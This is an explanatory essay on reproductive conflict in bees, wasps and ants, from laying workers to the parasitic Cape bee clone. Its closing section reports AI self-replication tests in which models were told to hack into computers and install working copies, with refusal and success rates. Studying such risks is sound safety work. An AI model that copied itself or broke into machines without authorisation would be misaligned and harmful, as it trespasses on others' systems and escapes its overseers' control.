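Beekeepers can often rescue a queenless colony by giving it a new queen, but many queens fail unnoticed. *Linking Measures of Colony and Individual Honey Bee Health to Survival* reports that about 60 per cent of queen failures happened over the winter, without any earlier sign of trouble. Just before they died, colonies commonly had no queen or one that laid only male eggs, though the share varied from 8 to 50 per cent between sites and years.

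### Laying workers and the last drones

Biologists call a colony "hopelessly queenless" if it has lost its queen and cannot raise another. Cardoen, Ernst and colleagues (2011) created two such colonies by removing the queens and destroying every queen cell the workers built (*Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*). They marked newly emerged workers and began collecting them 18 days after removing the queens. Some of these workers had ovaries with eggs more than 1.1 millimetres long, close to full size, while others of the same age had no visible egg cells.

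The delay fits the time a colony needs to replace its queen. Larvae also restrain workers' ovaries, and workers have sealed the last larvae into their cells by about day 12. In a colony that replaces its queen, the new queen has usually emerged by then.

Cardoen and colleagues also compared the blood of fertile and sterile workers. Virus proteins were 10 to 20 times as abundant in the sterile workers, although all the workers in a colony were full sisters. Infection may keep the ovaries from developing, or workers that remain sterile may have weaker defences. Five samples from two colonies are too few to determine which explanation is correct.

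Policing stops in these colonies, and relatedness can explain why. While the queen lives, a worker who eats another worker's egg frees the cell for a brother. Once the queen is gone, only a worker's son can take the cell, so eating the egg gains her nothing unless she lays there herself. Many workers then lay at once. Beekeepers recognise a laying-worker colony partly by several eggs in one cell or eggs stuck to its side walls.

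The workers' eggs produce only drones (male bees). According to *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population*, laying workers use every available cell. Most cells are worker-sized, so the drones are usually smaller than a queen's sons.

The colony now has little time to raise drones, which take more than three weeks to develop. An egg laid on day 18 becomes an adult after day 40, when the colony's youngest workers are about three weeks old and no new workers are replacing those that die. The colony dwindles and dies, and any drones that mate are its last contribution to the next generation.

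### Rebel workers

A colony can also be without a queen for a while after it swarms. The old queen leaves with the swarm, and the workers that stay behind rear her last eggs before a new queen takes over. *Swarming Generates Rebel Workers in Honeybees* (2012) reported that workers that grow up in this gap have more ovarioles than other workers and smaller glands for making brood food. These "rebel" workers put more effort into laying male eggs than into rearing brood, whether or not the colony has a new queen.

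The immediate cause is a lack of the queen's mandibular pheromone while the larvae are feeding. The proposed evolutionary cause is a fall in relatedness, because the new queen is the workers' sister and her offspring are their nieces and nephews. With ten fathers, a worker's relatedness to the colony's new females falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and to the queen's sons from 0.25 to 0.15, while her relatedness to her own sons stays at 0.5.

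Swarming also removes the older workers' relatedness incentive to police each other. The new queen and the other workers are all their sisters, so they are equally related, by 0.15, to the sons of either. The new queen's daughters do have an incentive to police, because they are related by 0.25 to their brothers and by only about 0.075 to an older worker's sons. But they do not emerge until some weeks after the swarm leaves.

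In *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites*, Kuszewska, Miler and colleagues (2018) tested whether rebels also lay in other colonies. They split each of four colonies near Krakow into a half with a queen and a half without one while the larvae were feeding, then reunited the halves once the cells were sealed. Normal and rebel workers therefore came from the same queen and lived in the same hive as adults. When the marked bees were 15 days old, the researchers searched all 31 colonies in the apiary, comb by comb.

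Between 20.5 and 38.9 per cent of the rebels had moved to another colony, compared with 2.6 to 7.6 per cent of the normal workers. Rebels favoured queenless colonies, where their eggs would be safer, even after allowing for the number of colonies of each kind. Normal workers showed no such preference.

However, the rebels may have entered other hives by mistake, as honeybees often do. A bee that puts more resources into her ovaries may also be worse at learning where she lives. Rebels that moved had more ovarioles than those that stayed, which fits a strategy of laying eggs in other colonies. But Kuszewska and colleagues examined the bees' ovaries and did not look for their sons, so the study does not show that moving helped the rebels reproduce.

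### Replacing a queen who is still alive

Workers may also raise a new queen when the old one is alive but laying poorly, which beekeepers call supersedure. *A mathematical model to estimate the seasonal change in apparent longevity* describes a colony that had several queen cells on 10 May 2013 and a new queen in place of the old one by 26 May. Colonies with such "queen events" are 3.1 times as likely to die in the next 50 days, according to figures cited in *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production* (McAfee, Chapman and colleagues, 2025).

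McAfee and colleagues wanted to know how workers detect a failing queen. They had already found that virus infections shrink queens' ovaries and that colonies with heavily infected queens are more likely to build supersedure cells. They suspected that the queen's pheromone was the link, so they measured seven of its compounds in the heads of three sets of queens.

| Queens | What the researchers compared | Result for methyl oleate |
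|---|---|---|
| 27 caged queens, experimentally infected | Amount of virus | Lower in queens with more virus |
| 29 queens from field colonies | Amount of virus and ovary mass | No significant link to virus, but higher in queens with heavier ovaries |
| 20 queens, half of them caged inside the colony to restrict laying | Small and large ovaries | Lower in the caged queens, which had small ovaries |

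Methyl oleate was the only compound significantly linked to viral infection in the caged queens. Restricting laying also lowered methyl oleate, which suggests that infection lowers it indirectly, by shrinking the ovaries.

The researchers then tested whether methyl oleate affects workers. They divided 30 queenless colonies into three groups of ten, which received no pheromone, the five-compound mandibular pheromone, or that blend plus methyl oleate. By the study's statistical model, colonies given both built about a quarter as many queen cells as colonies without pheromone, a significant difference. Colonies given only the five-compound blend built about half as many, but that difference was not significant.

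This does not show that adding methyl oleate made the blend work better. The paper reports significant differences only in comparison with colonies without pheromone, and ten colonies per group may be too few to detect a twofold difference between the blends. UBC's press release, *Why honey bees overthrow their queen* (2025), goes further, stating that colonies given methyl oleate were "much less likely" to rear queens than colonies given blends without it.

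The trial also used colonies that had no queen, so it tested emergency queen rearing. Nobody has tested whether extra methyl oleate would stop workers from replacing an infected queen or from finishing queen cells they had already begun. In a later review, *Viral influence on chemical communication in eusocial insects*, Adams, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) still describe the mechanisms linking viruses to pheromones as poorly understood.

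The results fit an honest signal. Methyl oleate falls with ovary size whether the cause is infection or restricted laying, so it gives workers information about how many eggs the queen can produce. If the ovaries themselves release it, as McAfee and colleagues suggest but have not tested, a queen with small ovaries could not easily fake a high level. But the researchers point out that their results also fit queen control, because less of the pheromone could fail to suppress the workers.

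Relatedness gives another reason to expect a queen to signal her decline honestly. In a colony with ten fathers, a worker's average relatedness is 0.275 to the old queen's sons and daughters and 0.15 to a sister queen's. Replacing the old queen therefore benefits the worker if the new queen would have more than about 1.8 times as many offspring. The old queen is related by 0.5 to her own offspring and 0.25 to her daughter's, so replacement benefits her if the new queen would have more than twice as many. If a sixth of replacement attempts fail, both thresholds rise by about a fifth. Because the thresholds are close, a honeybee queen has little to gain by hiding her decline. A queen who had mated once would have more to gain, because her workers' threshold would be only 1.3.

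### The competition phase in bumblebees

In the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, workers turn against the queen while she is still laying. Several weeks into the colony's only season, some workers begin to lay eggs too, a moment biologists call the competition point. The queen and workers then attack each other, break open egg cells and eat each other's eggs, and workers sometimes kill the queen.

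The queen still produces most of the males in this species, unlike in *B. wilmattae*, where workers do. Holland, Zanette and colleagues report in *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers* that, after the competition point, fewer than 5 per cent of worker-laid eggs survive for more than two hours. The workers' few adult sons reproduce about as well as the queen's, according to *Worker-Born Males Are Smaller but Have Similar Reproduction Ability to Queen-Born Males*.

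Holland and colleagues tested whether colonies begin policing only when their own workers start to lay. They put 744 worker-laid eggs into ten colonies, before and after the competition point. Some eggs came from the colony's own workers and others from workers of another colony. Colonies destroyed most of the eggs at both stages, so they can police before their own workers start to lay. Before the competition point, 24 per cent of the eggs from the colony's own workers remained after 20 hours, compared with 15 per cent of the foreign ones. Workers from other colonies sometimes enter and lay, and theirs are normally the only worker-laid eggs a young colony meets.

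The trigger for the competition phase is less clear. One proposal is that workers respond when the queen switches from laying female eggs to laying male ones. This makes sense in terms of relatedness, because bumblebee queens mate once. A worker gains 0.25 in relatedness if she replaces a brother with her own son, but loses 0.25 if she replaces a sister who would have become a queen.

It is unclear how workers would notice the switch. In *The effect of the brood and the queen on early gene expression*, Santos, Galbraith and colleagues (2022) summarise experiments on a related species, *B. impatiens*, in which young larvae made workers lay less. Male and female larvae had similar effects, so workers probably do not learn of the switch from the larvae. The experiments do not rule out that workers detect it from the eggs or the queen.

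There is better evidence that the queen's condition matters. *Costs of reproduction are present but latent in eusocial bumblebee queens* notes that removing a *B. terrestris* queen's eggs makes workers more aggressive towards her. In *B. impatiens*, the queen and young larvae both reduce worker laying, while pupae increase it. When a queen lays fewer eggs, the nest has fewer young larvae and proportionally more pupae, so her decline could weaken both her own effect and that of the larvae. The queen's effect seems to be stronger than the brood's. After three days, her presence had changed the activity of 17 genes in workers' brains, and the brood had changed none.

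The cue for workers to lay eggs may also be in the nest. *Nest wax triggers worker reproduction in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* attributes worker laying to the wax, and Holland and colleagues think the likely trigger is a change in the chemistry of the queen, the nest or both.

Colony size could matter because a bumblebee queen has to approach her workers to restrain them, and she can reach a smaller share of them as the colony grows. *The Effect of Group Size on the Interplay between Dominance and Reproduction* compares her to the dominant worker in a queenless group, who wins her position by fighting. But the competition phase probably doesn't require a large workforce. *Social Context and Reproductive Potential Affect Worker Reproductive Decisions* describes colonies that were all kept at 20 workers to exclude the effect of crowding, and were still checked daily for the start of that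 phase.

Workers can lay long before they normally do, which counts against the idea that they follow a timetable of their own. When Holland and colleagues took workers from colonies that had not reached the competition point and kept them without a queen in groups of three to five, some were laying within nine days. Workers that move into another colony may also lay there before its competition point, and some of their sons reach adulthood. A vigorous queen therefore does not make laying impossible. Workers seem to hold back in their own colony, and the queen and her brood are the most likely source of the cues they use to decide when to start laying.

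### Why wasp workers kill their queen

Many wasp workers also begin laying late in the season, as the Danish Saxon wasps did. Some workers go further and kill the queen.

For *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp* (2015), Loope continuously filmed colonies of *Dolichovespula arenaria*, a North American yellowjacket, in the laboratory and collected others from the wild.

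Workers killed queens mainly in colonies where the workers were closely related to each other. The queen eats workers' eggs, attacks workers that lay and fills cells with her own eggs, so killing her lets workers produce the males. If the queen mated once, even a worker that lays no eggs gains, because she is related to her sisters' sons by 0.375 and to her brothers by only 0.25.

Loope's strongest evidence comes from queens that had mated twice. If the two males father equal shares of the workers, a nephew is worth as much to a worker as a brother. But if one male fathers 90 per cent of them, relatedness between workers rises from 0.5 to 0.66, and a nephew is worth 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a brother. Queen killing was linked to unequal paternity as well as to the number of fathers. Mating with several males might protect a queen in some other way, such as by making her colony healthier,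 but that would not so easily explain why the division of paternity matters.

Loope inferred the killings in wild colonies from the absence of a queen in a mature nest, so some of those queens may have died of other causes. It is also unclear how workers could tell how closely related they are. Loope suggested to the Live Science journalist Choi that workers in colonies with several fathers may smell more varied, but they did not in the Danish Saxon wasps, which belong to the same genus.

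When workers kill the queen depends on what her remaining eggs will become, not on relatedness, which is the same in June as in September. Early in the season, her eggs become the workers that will rear the colony's breeders, so killing her would end the colony. Later, her remaining eggs are mostly males and new queens. Workers can replace the males with their own sons, but they cannot replace the new queens.

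Suppose a colony could rear 100 males with or without its queen. If the queen dies, a worker who lays no eggs gains by having 100 nephews instead of 100 brothers, but loses the new queens her mother would have produced.

| Fathers | Relatedness between workers | Gain from 100 nephews in place of 100 brothers | Killing pays if the queen would have produced fewer new queens than |
|---|---|---|---|
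| One | 0.75 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Two, with a 90:10 split | 0.66 | 8 | 12 |
| Two, with an equal split | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The number of new queens yet to be produced falls towards zero as the season ends, so a worker in a colony with one father eventually gains by killing her mother. A worker who lays some of the male eggs herself gains sooner, and could gain even if two fathers share paternity equally.

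Worker laying also harms the colony less at this stage. When a worker stops foraging in early summer, the colony loses the workers she would have fed and their labor. In autumn, it loses only her care for the last larvae, because it will not survive the winter and needs no workforce for next year. Honeybee colonies can live for years, which is one reason their workers replace a failing queen.

Workers can also kill queens in species whose colonies live for more than a year. *Queen execution in a monogynous ant* (Giehr and Heinze, 2021) describes a *Temnothorax* ant whose colonies last for years and have one queen who mated once. Shortly after hibernation, workers drove out or killed both related and unrelated queens. The colonies then lost workers and brood, but the surviving workers went on producing sons for several years. Queens in this species do not live long, so workers may lose less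 by killing one than the colony's long life would suggest.

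## Workers that escape control: anarchic honeybees and Cape bee parasites

A few honeybee workers breed even though a healthy queen is still laying. Some, known as anarchic workers, lay male eggs in their own colony. Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, can produce daughters without mating, and some take over and destroy other colonies.

### Anarchic honeybees

In 1994 Oldroyd and three colleagues described an Australian honeybee colony in which workers were producing many of the males alongside the queen. Nearly all of these workers had the same father, which suggested that they had inherited the trait. Oldroyd's group then bred from anarchic bees. *Development and behaviour of anarchistic honeybees* (Rinderer, Halling and Oldroyd, 1999) describes a line in which about 5 per cent of workers had developed ovaries and laid viable eggs. These workers did ordinary jobs and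 did not resemble queens, and other bees did not seem to attack them.

An anarchic worker has to overcome both the queen's pheromone and policing by other workers. Barron, Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2001), in *Worker reproduction in honey-bees (Apis) and the anarchic syndrome*, call anarchy a counterstrategy against policing.

According to *Sensory Response System of Social Behavior Tied to Female Reproductive Traits*, anarchic workers have smaller ovaries than ordinary workers on average but are more likely to lay beside a queen. Larger ovaries therefore do not explain their laying, and they are probably less sensitive to the queen's pheromone. Oldroyd and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that policing removed anarchic workers' eggs more slowly than other workers' eggs, possibly because of the queen-like esters on the anarchic eggs.

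Whether an anarchic worker develops her ovaries also depends on the other bees in her colony. Rinderer and colleagues moved day-old workers from anarchic colonies into either anarchic or normal host colonies. In the anarchic hosts, 9.1 per cent developed their ovaries, compared with 0.7 per cent in the normal hosts. They concluded that something in a normal colony polices ovary development before any eggs are laid, but they saw no sign that it was aggression. The hosts differed in their queens and brood as well as their workers, so the experiment does not show which of these restrained the ovaries.

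Genes also have a strong effect. Thompson, Kucharski and colleagues (2006), in *Towards a molecular definition of worker sterility*, kept anarchic and normal workers together in normal host colonies. For further study, they chose the colony with the largest difference between the two types in each of two years. In these two colonies, 40 and 33 per cent of the anarchic workers activated their ovaries, compared with 2 and 4 per cent of the normal ones. This selection is one reason the anarchic figures are so much higher than 0.7 per cent. Further breeding may also have strengthened the trait.

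Thompson and colleagues then measured the activity of about 5,500 genes, roughly 40 per cent of the honeybee's total, in four-day-old workers whose ovaries did not yet differ visibly. Only three genes clearly differed, and all three were 1.65 to 2.1 times more active in normal workers. Two code for proteins in royal jelly, which nurse bees feed to larvae. The third probably helps bind fats.

The genes with the next strongest evidence also tended to be more active in normal workers. Thompson and colleagues inferred that a worker's ovaries develop unless a set of genes switches them off. The evidence for this is modest. The trend was clear in workers' abdomens (19 of the top 20 genes) but could have been chance in their heads (16 of 20). A line bred for one trait can also differ from ordinary bees in genes unrelated to laying. The change in royal jelly gene activity is more likely to result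 from a shift away from nursing than to cause it. The mutation behind anarchy had not been mapped.

### Why anarchy stays rare

An anarchic worker depends on nestmates that do not share her trait. Thompson and colleagues describe anarchic workers as less sensitive to queen and brood pheromones and inclined to neglect larvae. Colonies made up of such workers cannot sustain themselves, although in 1999 the line's workers had seemed to do their jobs normally. In a mostly normal colony, an anarchic worker can leave the nursing to others, but most of her sisters there destroy worker-laid eggs.

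The way bees inherit the trait may also hide it. Breeding results suggest that a few genes, possibly only two, control it. If a worker needed two copies of a particular variant at each of two genes, and one in ten copies of each gene in the population were that variant, only one worker in 10,000 would have the full set. Selection could then spread or remove the variants only slowly, because most bees carrying them would behave normally.

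### How Cape workers produce daughters

The Cape honeybee lives in the fynbos, a narrow belt of shrubland in the far south of South Africa. Its workers reproduce by thelytoky, the production of daughters from unfertilised eggs. When a bee makes an egg, cell division produces four sets of chromosomes, and normally three are lost. An egg with the remaining set develops into a male if unfertilised and a female if fertilised. In thelytoky, two of the four sets fuse, as Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues (2018) explain in *Viable Triploid Honey Bees (Apis mellifera capensis) Are Reliably Produced*.

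This happens in more than 99 per cent of eggs laid by Cape workers and fewer than 1 per cent of those laid by other honeybee workers (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016, *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*). Cape workers also have 10 to 20 ovarioles, compared with 1 to 5 in other honeybee workers.

A daughter produced this way has nearly all her mother's genes, so her mother's relatedness to her is close to 1. In a colony with ten fathers, a worker's relatedness to the queen's daughters averages 0.3. A Cape worker gains about 0.7 in relatedness by replacing one of the queen's daughters with her own, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary worker that replaces a brother with a son.

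A Cape worker gains most if the colony raises her daughter as a queen. The new queen can then mate and head a colony, and her offspring are related to the worker by about 0.5, as the worker's own would be. If the new queen were an average sister instead, her offspring would be related to the worker by 0.15. *Sex and the single bee*, from the University of Sydney's BEE lab, calls a worker's daughter becoming queen "genetic reincarnation".

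Cape bee workers often reproduce during swarming. Wallberg and colleagues cite studies in which workers were the mothers of 40 to 60 per cent of the young queens raised then, and of up to 10 per cent of the young workers. At other times, workers rarely lay if their colony has a queen, and most Cape bees still have two parents.

Thelytoky can also save a colony. A hopelessly queenless colony of ordinary honeybees can raise only a last batch of males, but a Cape colony can raise a new queen from a worker's egg. In *Cape Honey Bee Apis mellifera capensis Escholtz* (2011), Ellis suggests that the trait may have spread in this region because the Cape is windy. Many young queens may be lost on their mating flights, which would favor colonies that could replace them. Even several laying workers cannot match one queen's output, though, so the colony dwindles unless it raises a new queen.

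### How parasites take over a colony

Some Cape workers also reproduce in colonies of other honeybees, especially those of *A. m. scutellata*, the savannah honeybee of northern South Africa.

A parasitic Cape worker must first enter another colony. Honeybees often drift into the wrong hive when beekeepers keep many hives close together, and Cape workers also seek out colonies that are weak or have no queen. Beekman and colleagues reported in 2002 that guards at savannah bee nests did not treat Cape workers differently from other bees.

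Once inside a host colony, a Cape worker may start to produce queen pheromones. If she develops fully, 9-ODA becomes the main compound in her mandibular glands, as it is in a queen's. The host workers feed her protein-rich food, which helps her ovaries develop. On average, a Cape worker takes about six and a half days to become reproductively active.

The Cape worker then lays eggs that develop into more Cape workers. Martin and colleagues (2002) reported that parasitic workers evade policing, so the hosts rear many of these eggs as their own brood. The host queen disappears during the infestation. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2018) describes a pheromone contest that usually ends in the queen's death, while Ellis says that her loss is not fully understood.

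The colony's workforce then shrinks. The parasites' daughters mostly lay eggs instead of foraging or rearing brood, and no new host workers replace those that die. An ordinary worker lives for about six weeks and an egg-laying parasite for three to five months, so the parasites can outlive the bees that feed them. When the colony collapses, the surviving parasites move to other colonies. Science Times (2021) reports Oldroyd's comparison with a tumour, whose cells can be unhealthy and still spread if there are enough of them to exploit the host.

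### The clone that began with one worker

A South African beekeeper, George Onions, described most of this in 1912. In 1901 he had found hundreds of fresh eggs in a hive and clipped the queen's wings, believing that she had mated. She turned out to be a virgin, and dark workers that had entered his Italian bees' colony had laid the eggs. He later found that such workers produced females even though their sperm-storage organs were empty. Critics replied that the workers must have mated. Verma and Ruttner did not show how the eggs get their second set of chromosomes until 1983, according to *Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees* (Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues, 2022).

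For most of the twentieth century, a zone where the two subspecies interbreed kept Cape bees in the south. After 1970, South African beekeepers began to earn more by renting out hives for pollination, so they moved their colonies around the country. Beekeepers contained two small outbreaks in the 1980s. In 1990 and 1991 they took Cape colonies north, and savannah colonies to the Cape and back, which started a much larger outbreak. The government banned moving either subspecies across the zone in 1993, but the parasites were already well established in the north.

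Genetic markers show that all the parasites in the savannah bee's range descend from one worker. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019), they occupied about 275,000 square kilometres by 2019, which is more than a fifth of South Africa.

Estimates of the damage differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Mumoki and colleagues' 2022 history puts losses in 1993 at 50,000 to 100,000 colonies. Neumann and Pirk report losses of thousands of colonies a year since 1990. Beekeepers surveyed for 2009 to 2011 lost about 41 per cent of their colonies a year to all causes, of which the parasites were a significant one. According to Science Times, the clone causes 10 per cent of South African colonies to collapse every year. Other sources report that most colonies are wild and that the parasites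 live only in apiaries, so this figure probably refers to beekeepers' colonies.

The clone was still alive more than 30 years after it began. Cape bee researcher Robin Crewe said in a lecture that the parasites occur only in apiaries because wild colonies are too far apart for them to find. He also said it was unclear whether this kind of parasitism would survive in the long run. The Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study summarised the lecture in *The Fascination of Bees* (2026).

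### The search for the thelytoky gene

When researchers crossed Cape bees with other honeybees, the results generally fitted a single recessive gene, which they named *th*. A worker would need two copies of the Cape version to produce daughters without mating, an ability called thelytoky. One group mapped the gene to chromosome 13 and proposed that a deletion of nine DNA letters caused thelytoky. A later study could not repeat the result and found the same deletion in honeybees without thelytoky.

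Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees with those of 20 other African honeybees. The genomes were very similar overall, but at 45 positions all the Cape bees had one DNA letter and all the others had another. These positions were in or near one gene on chromosome 1, *Ethr*, which codes for a hormone receptor, and three genes of unknown function on chromosome 11, including *GB45239*.

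In *A single SNP turns a social honey bee (Apis mellifera) worker into a selfish parasite* (2019), Aumer, Stolle and colleagues proposed a different cause. They studied the offspring of one Cape queen, in which some workers laid eggs that became females and others laid eggs that became males. A single-letter DNA change matched this difference. The change is on chromosome 1, in a stretch of DNA that bees inherit as a block with *Ethr*. The researchers also suggested that the Cape version is harmful. In a press text republished in innovations-report's *From nurses to conquerors*, they suspected that it works only alongside the normal version, or that a bee without the normal version dies. This would explain why thelytoky has not spread to other honeybees, but it conflicts with the idea that the gene is recessive, since a recessive gene needs two Cape copies to take effect.

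Christmas, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Social Parasitism in the Honeybee (Apis mellifera) Is Not Controlled by a Single SNP*, tested this claim on genomes from around the world. The supposed thelytoky version was common in some populations that do not reproduce this way, and it was missing from three Cape queens that had developed from unfertilised eggs. The change therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for thelytoky, and it probably matched the trait in Aumer's colony because the two happened to be inherited together there.

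The following year, Yagound, Dogantzis and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Single Gene Causes Thelytokous Parthenogenesis* that *GB45239* lets Cape workers produce daughters without mating. They inseminated Cape queens with semen from savannah males, then inseminated the hybrid daughters with semen from Cape males. If a single gene, *th*, controlled the trait, half of the resulting workers should have two Cape copies of it and be able to produce daughters. The researchers sequenced the genomes of these workers' daughters, along with those of their parents and grandparents. Every daughter carried the Cape markers at *GB45239*, and no other part of the genome matched the trait. In a worldwide sample, only Cape bees had those markers. The researchers think the gene probably controls the fusion of the two chromosome sets in the egg.

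The evidence for *GB45239* is stronger, since it comes from controlled crosses and comparisons between populations, and the gene had already turned up in Wallberg's earlier scan. In the University of Sydney's *Virgin birth has scientists buzzing* (2020), Oldroyd said the mystery was solved. Mumoki and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2019 paper with Aumer, still described the conclusions as conflicting in 2022. They called for experiments that silence or edit the genes, which would show whether changing *GB45239* changes how a worker reproduces.

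A gene for thelytoky would not by itself explain parasitism, because a parasite also needs ovaries that activate readily and glands that produce a queen's pheromones. Wallberg and colleagues found strongly differentiated DNA on 13 of the honeybee's 16 chromosomes, so other genes may well contribute to these traits.

### What limits the clone

Self-fertilising eggs lose genetic variety over generations. As an egg forms, matching chromosomes swap pieces. If one swap occurs between a gene and the centromere (the point where the two halves of a chromosome join), the two chromosome sets that fuse have a 50% chance of carrying the same copy of that gene. If this happened in every generation, only about one bee in 1,000 would still have two different copies after ten generations.

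Having two identical copies of a gene is often fatal. If the gene is the one that determines sex, for example, the bee develops as an abnormal male, and workers eat it as a larva. The Cape bee clone has still kept much of its genetic variety, partly because its chromosomes swap pieces less often and partly because offspring that lose this variety tend to die. The clone therefore loses some of its brood in every generation.

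The parasites also need a constant supply of new hosts because they kill the colonies they live in. On average, each infested colony has to infect at least one more before it dies, or the clone shrinks. Selection within the clone favours workers that quickly become false queens, since they leave the most offspring even if their host dies sooner. Hives kept close together let the clone persist, and beekeepers who move their hives lose more colonies. Mumoki and colleagues recommend using locally caught bees and moving hives less. According to Ellis, a colony is usually a complete loss once the parasites have taken over.

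A host queen can slow Cape bee parasites' development into false queens. For their 2018 study, Mumoki and colleagues collected 28 parasites from savannah bee colonies with a queen and 36 from colonies without one. They had expected the parasites to develop into false queens in both.

| Measure | Parasites from colonies with a queen | Parasites from colonies without a queen |
|---|---|---|
| Activated ovaries | 11% | 100% |
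| Share of 9-ODA in the mandibular gland compounds measured | 8% | 66% |

The gene for an enzyme that makes 9-ODA was also about five times as active in the parasites from queenless colonies. But the bees were field samples of unknown age, and the parasites in colonies with a queen may have arrived more recently. The causation could also be reversed if parasites with active ovaries get rid of the queen. Earlier work had found that the clone resists host queens' pheromones, and in this study a quarter of the parasites living with a queen did not have a clearly worker-like scent, so a queen probably delays a takeover more reliably than she prevents it.

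Host workers also throw parasites out. Neumann and Pirk put 50 newly emerged workers from each of three groups (clone workers, ordinary Cape workers and unrelated savannah workers) into four savannah bee colonies, all with queens. After ten days they removed the survivors, and 36 hours later they repeated the experiment with new bees. Between the two trials, average daily losses rose from 19.7 to 39.4 per cent for clone workers, from 16.8 to 31.4 per cent for ordinary Cape workers and from 13.8 to 21.3 per cent for savannah workers, though the last increase was not significant on that measure.

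If a constant 19.7 per cent of the clone workers disappeared each day, about 24 per cent would last the six and a half days they need to become reproductively active. At 39.4 per cent a day, only about 4 per cent would. Neumann and Pirk suggest that colonies learn to recognise parasites or have a kind of social immune memory. However, a separate survival analysis found that all three groups, including the savannah bees, disappeared faster the second time. The colonies may therefore have become less tolerant of newcomers in general, although they reacted most strongly to the clone. No colony received only savannah bees in the first round, so the experiment cannot separate learning about parasites from a general loss of tolerance.

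## Limiting the copying of AI agents by incapacity, deterrence or self-restraint

The Cape bee clone spreads because its workers produce near-copies of themselves, which other colonies rear. Computer programs are far easier to copy. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it.

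AI companies and safety researchers worry that agents could one day copy themselves without permission. A worker ant might not breed because she has no ovaries (incapacity), because other workers would eat her eggs (deterrence), or because she holds back even when her eggs would survive (self-restraint). The same three things could keep an agent from copying itself.

### What counts as reproduction

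"Reproduction" can mean several things for an AI agent.

| Form of copying | What is new | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a sub-agent | Another session of a model, which does part of the task and then ends | The agent, within limits set by its operator |
| Launching more instances | More running copies of the same service | The operator, or an agent that manages the service |
| Modifying a successor | A model with changed weights | The developer |
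| Copying weights to another machine | A second file that can run without the first | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

A copy is authorised if the people responsible for the model and for the machine have both allowed it. Anyone may put a publicly released model on their own computer, but an agent that puts the same model on a stranger's computer is trespassing, even if the technical steps are identical. Insects have no equivalent of this permission. Workers destroy eggs laid by other workers only where selection has favoured doing so.

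Modifying a successor is the newest of the four. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that changed some of its own 27 billion weights without the usual training. Its best edit raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. The preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, calls for a person to approve every model made by another model.

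### Replication tests up to late 2026

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024) reported that two AI systems had replicated themselves without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious in 2025, when Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built its test suite, RepliBench. Its 86 tasks cover the separate steps of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the steps and were improving fast. The models did well at obtaining computing power and badly at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI added that a model that succeeded at every step might still fail at the whole sequence.

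In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (May 2026) tested the whole sequence by telling each model to break into another computer and install a working copy there. The models with public weights could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and cannot transfer their own weights, so they installed a public model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

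| Model | What it installed | Runs it refused | Working copy, in runs it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 56% | 33% |
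| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 33% |

The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Claude Opus 4.6 can install a model on a computer it has broken into, not whether Claude can copy itself. Breaking in was not the main obstacle even for older models. Opus 4.5 gained full access in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. The rates are also rough, because most come from fewer than 50 runs.

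The test conditions were easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, its address was in the instructions, and it had graphics processors (the chips that run most large models) powerful enough for the copy. Air and colleagues did not test finding such machines on the open internet, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who thought the results might look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. He pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine would be very conspicuous.

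Smaller models would weaken both objections. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with up to 30 billion weights could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

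In the same research, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The tests left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Extrapolating from the past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with replicators possible soon afterwards. They expect such replicators to be slow, doubling in number over days.

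All these figures describe what models can do when told to. Models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously in those tests, as Air and colleagues report.

### AI models compared with organisms

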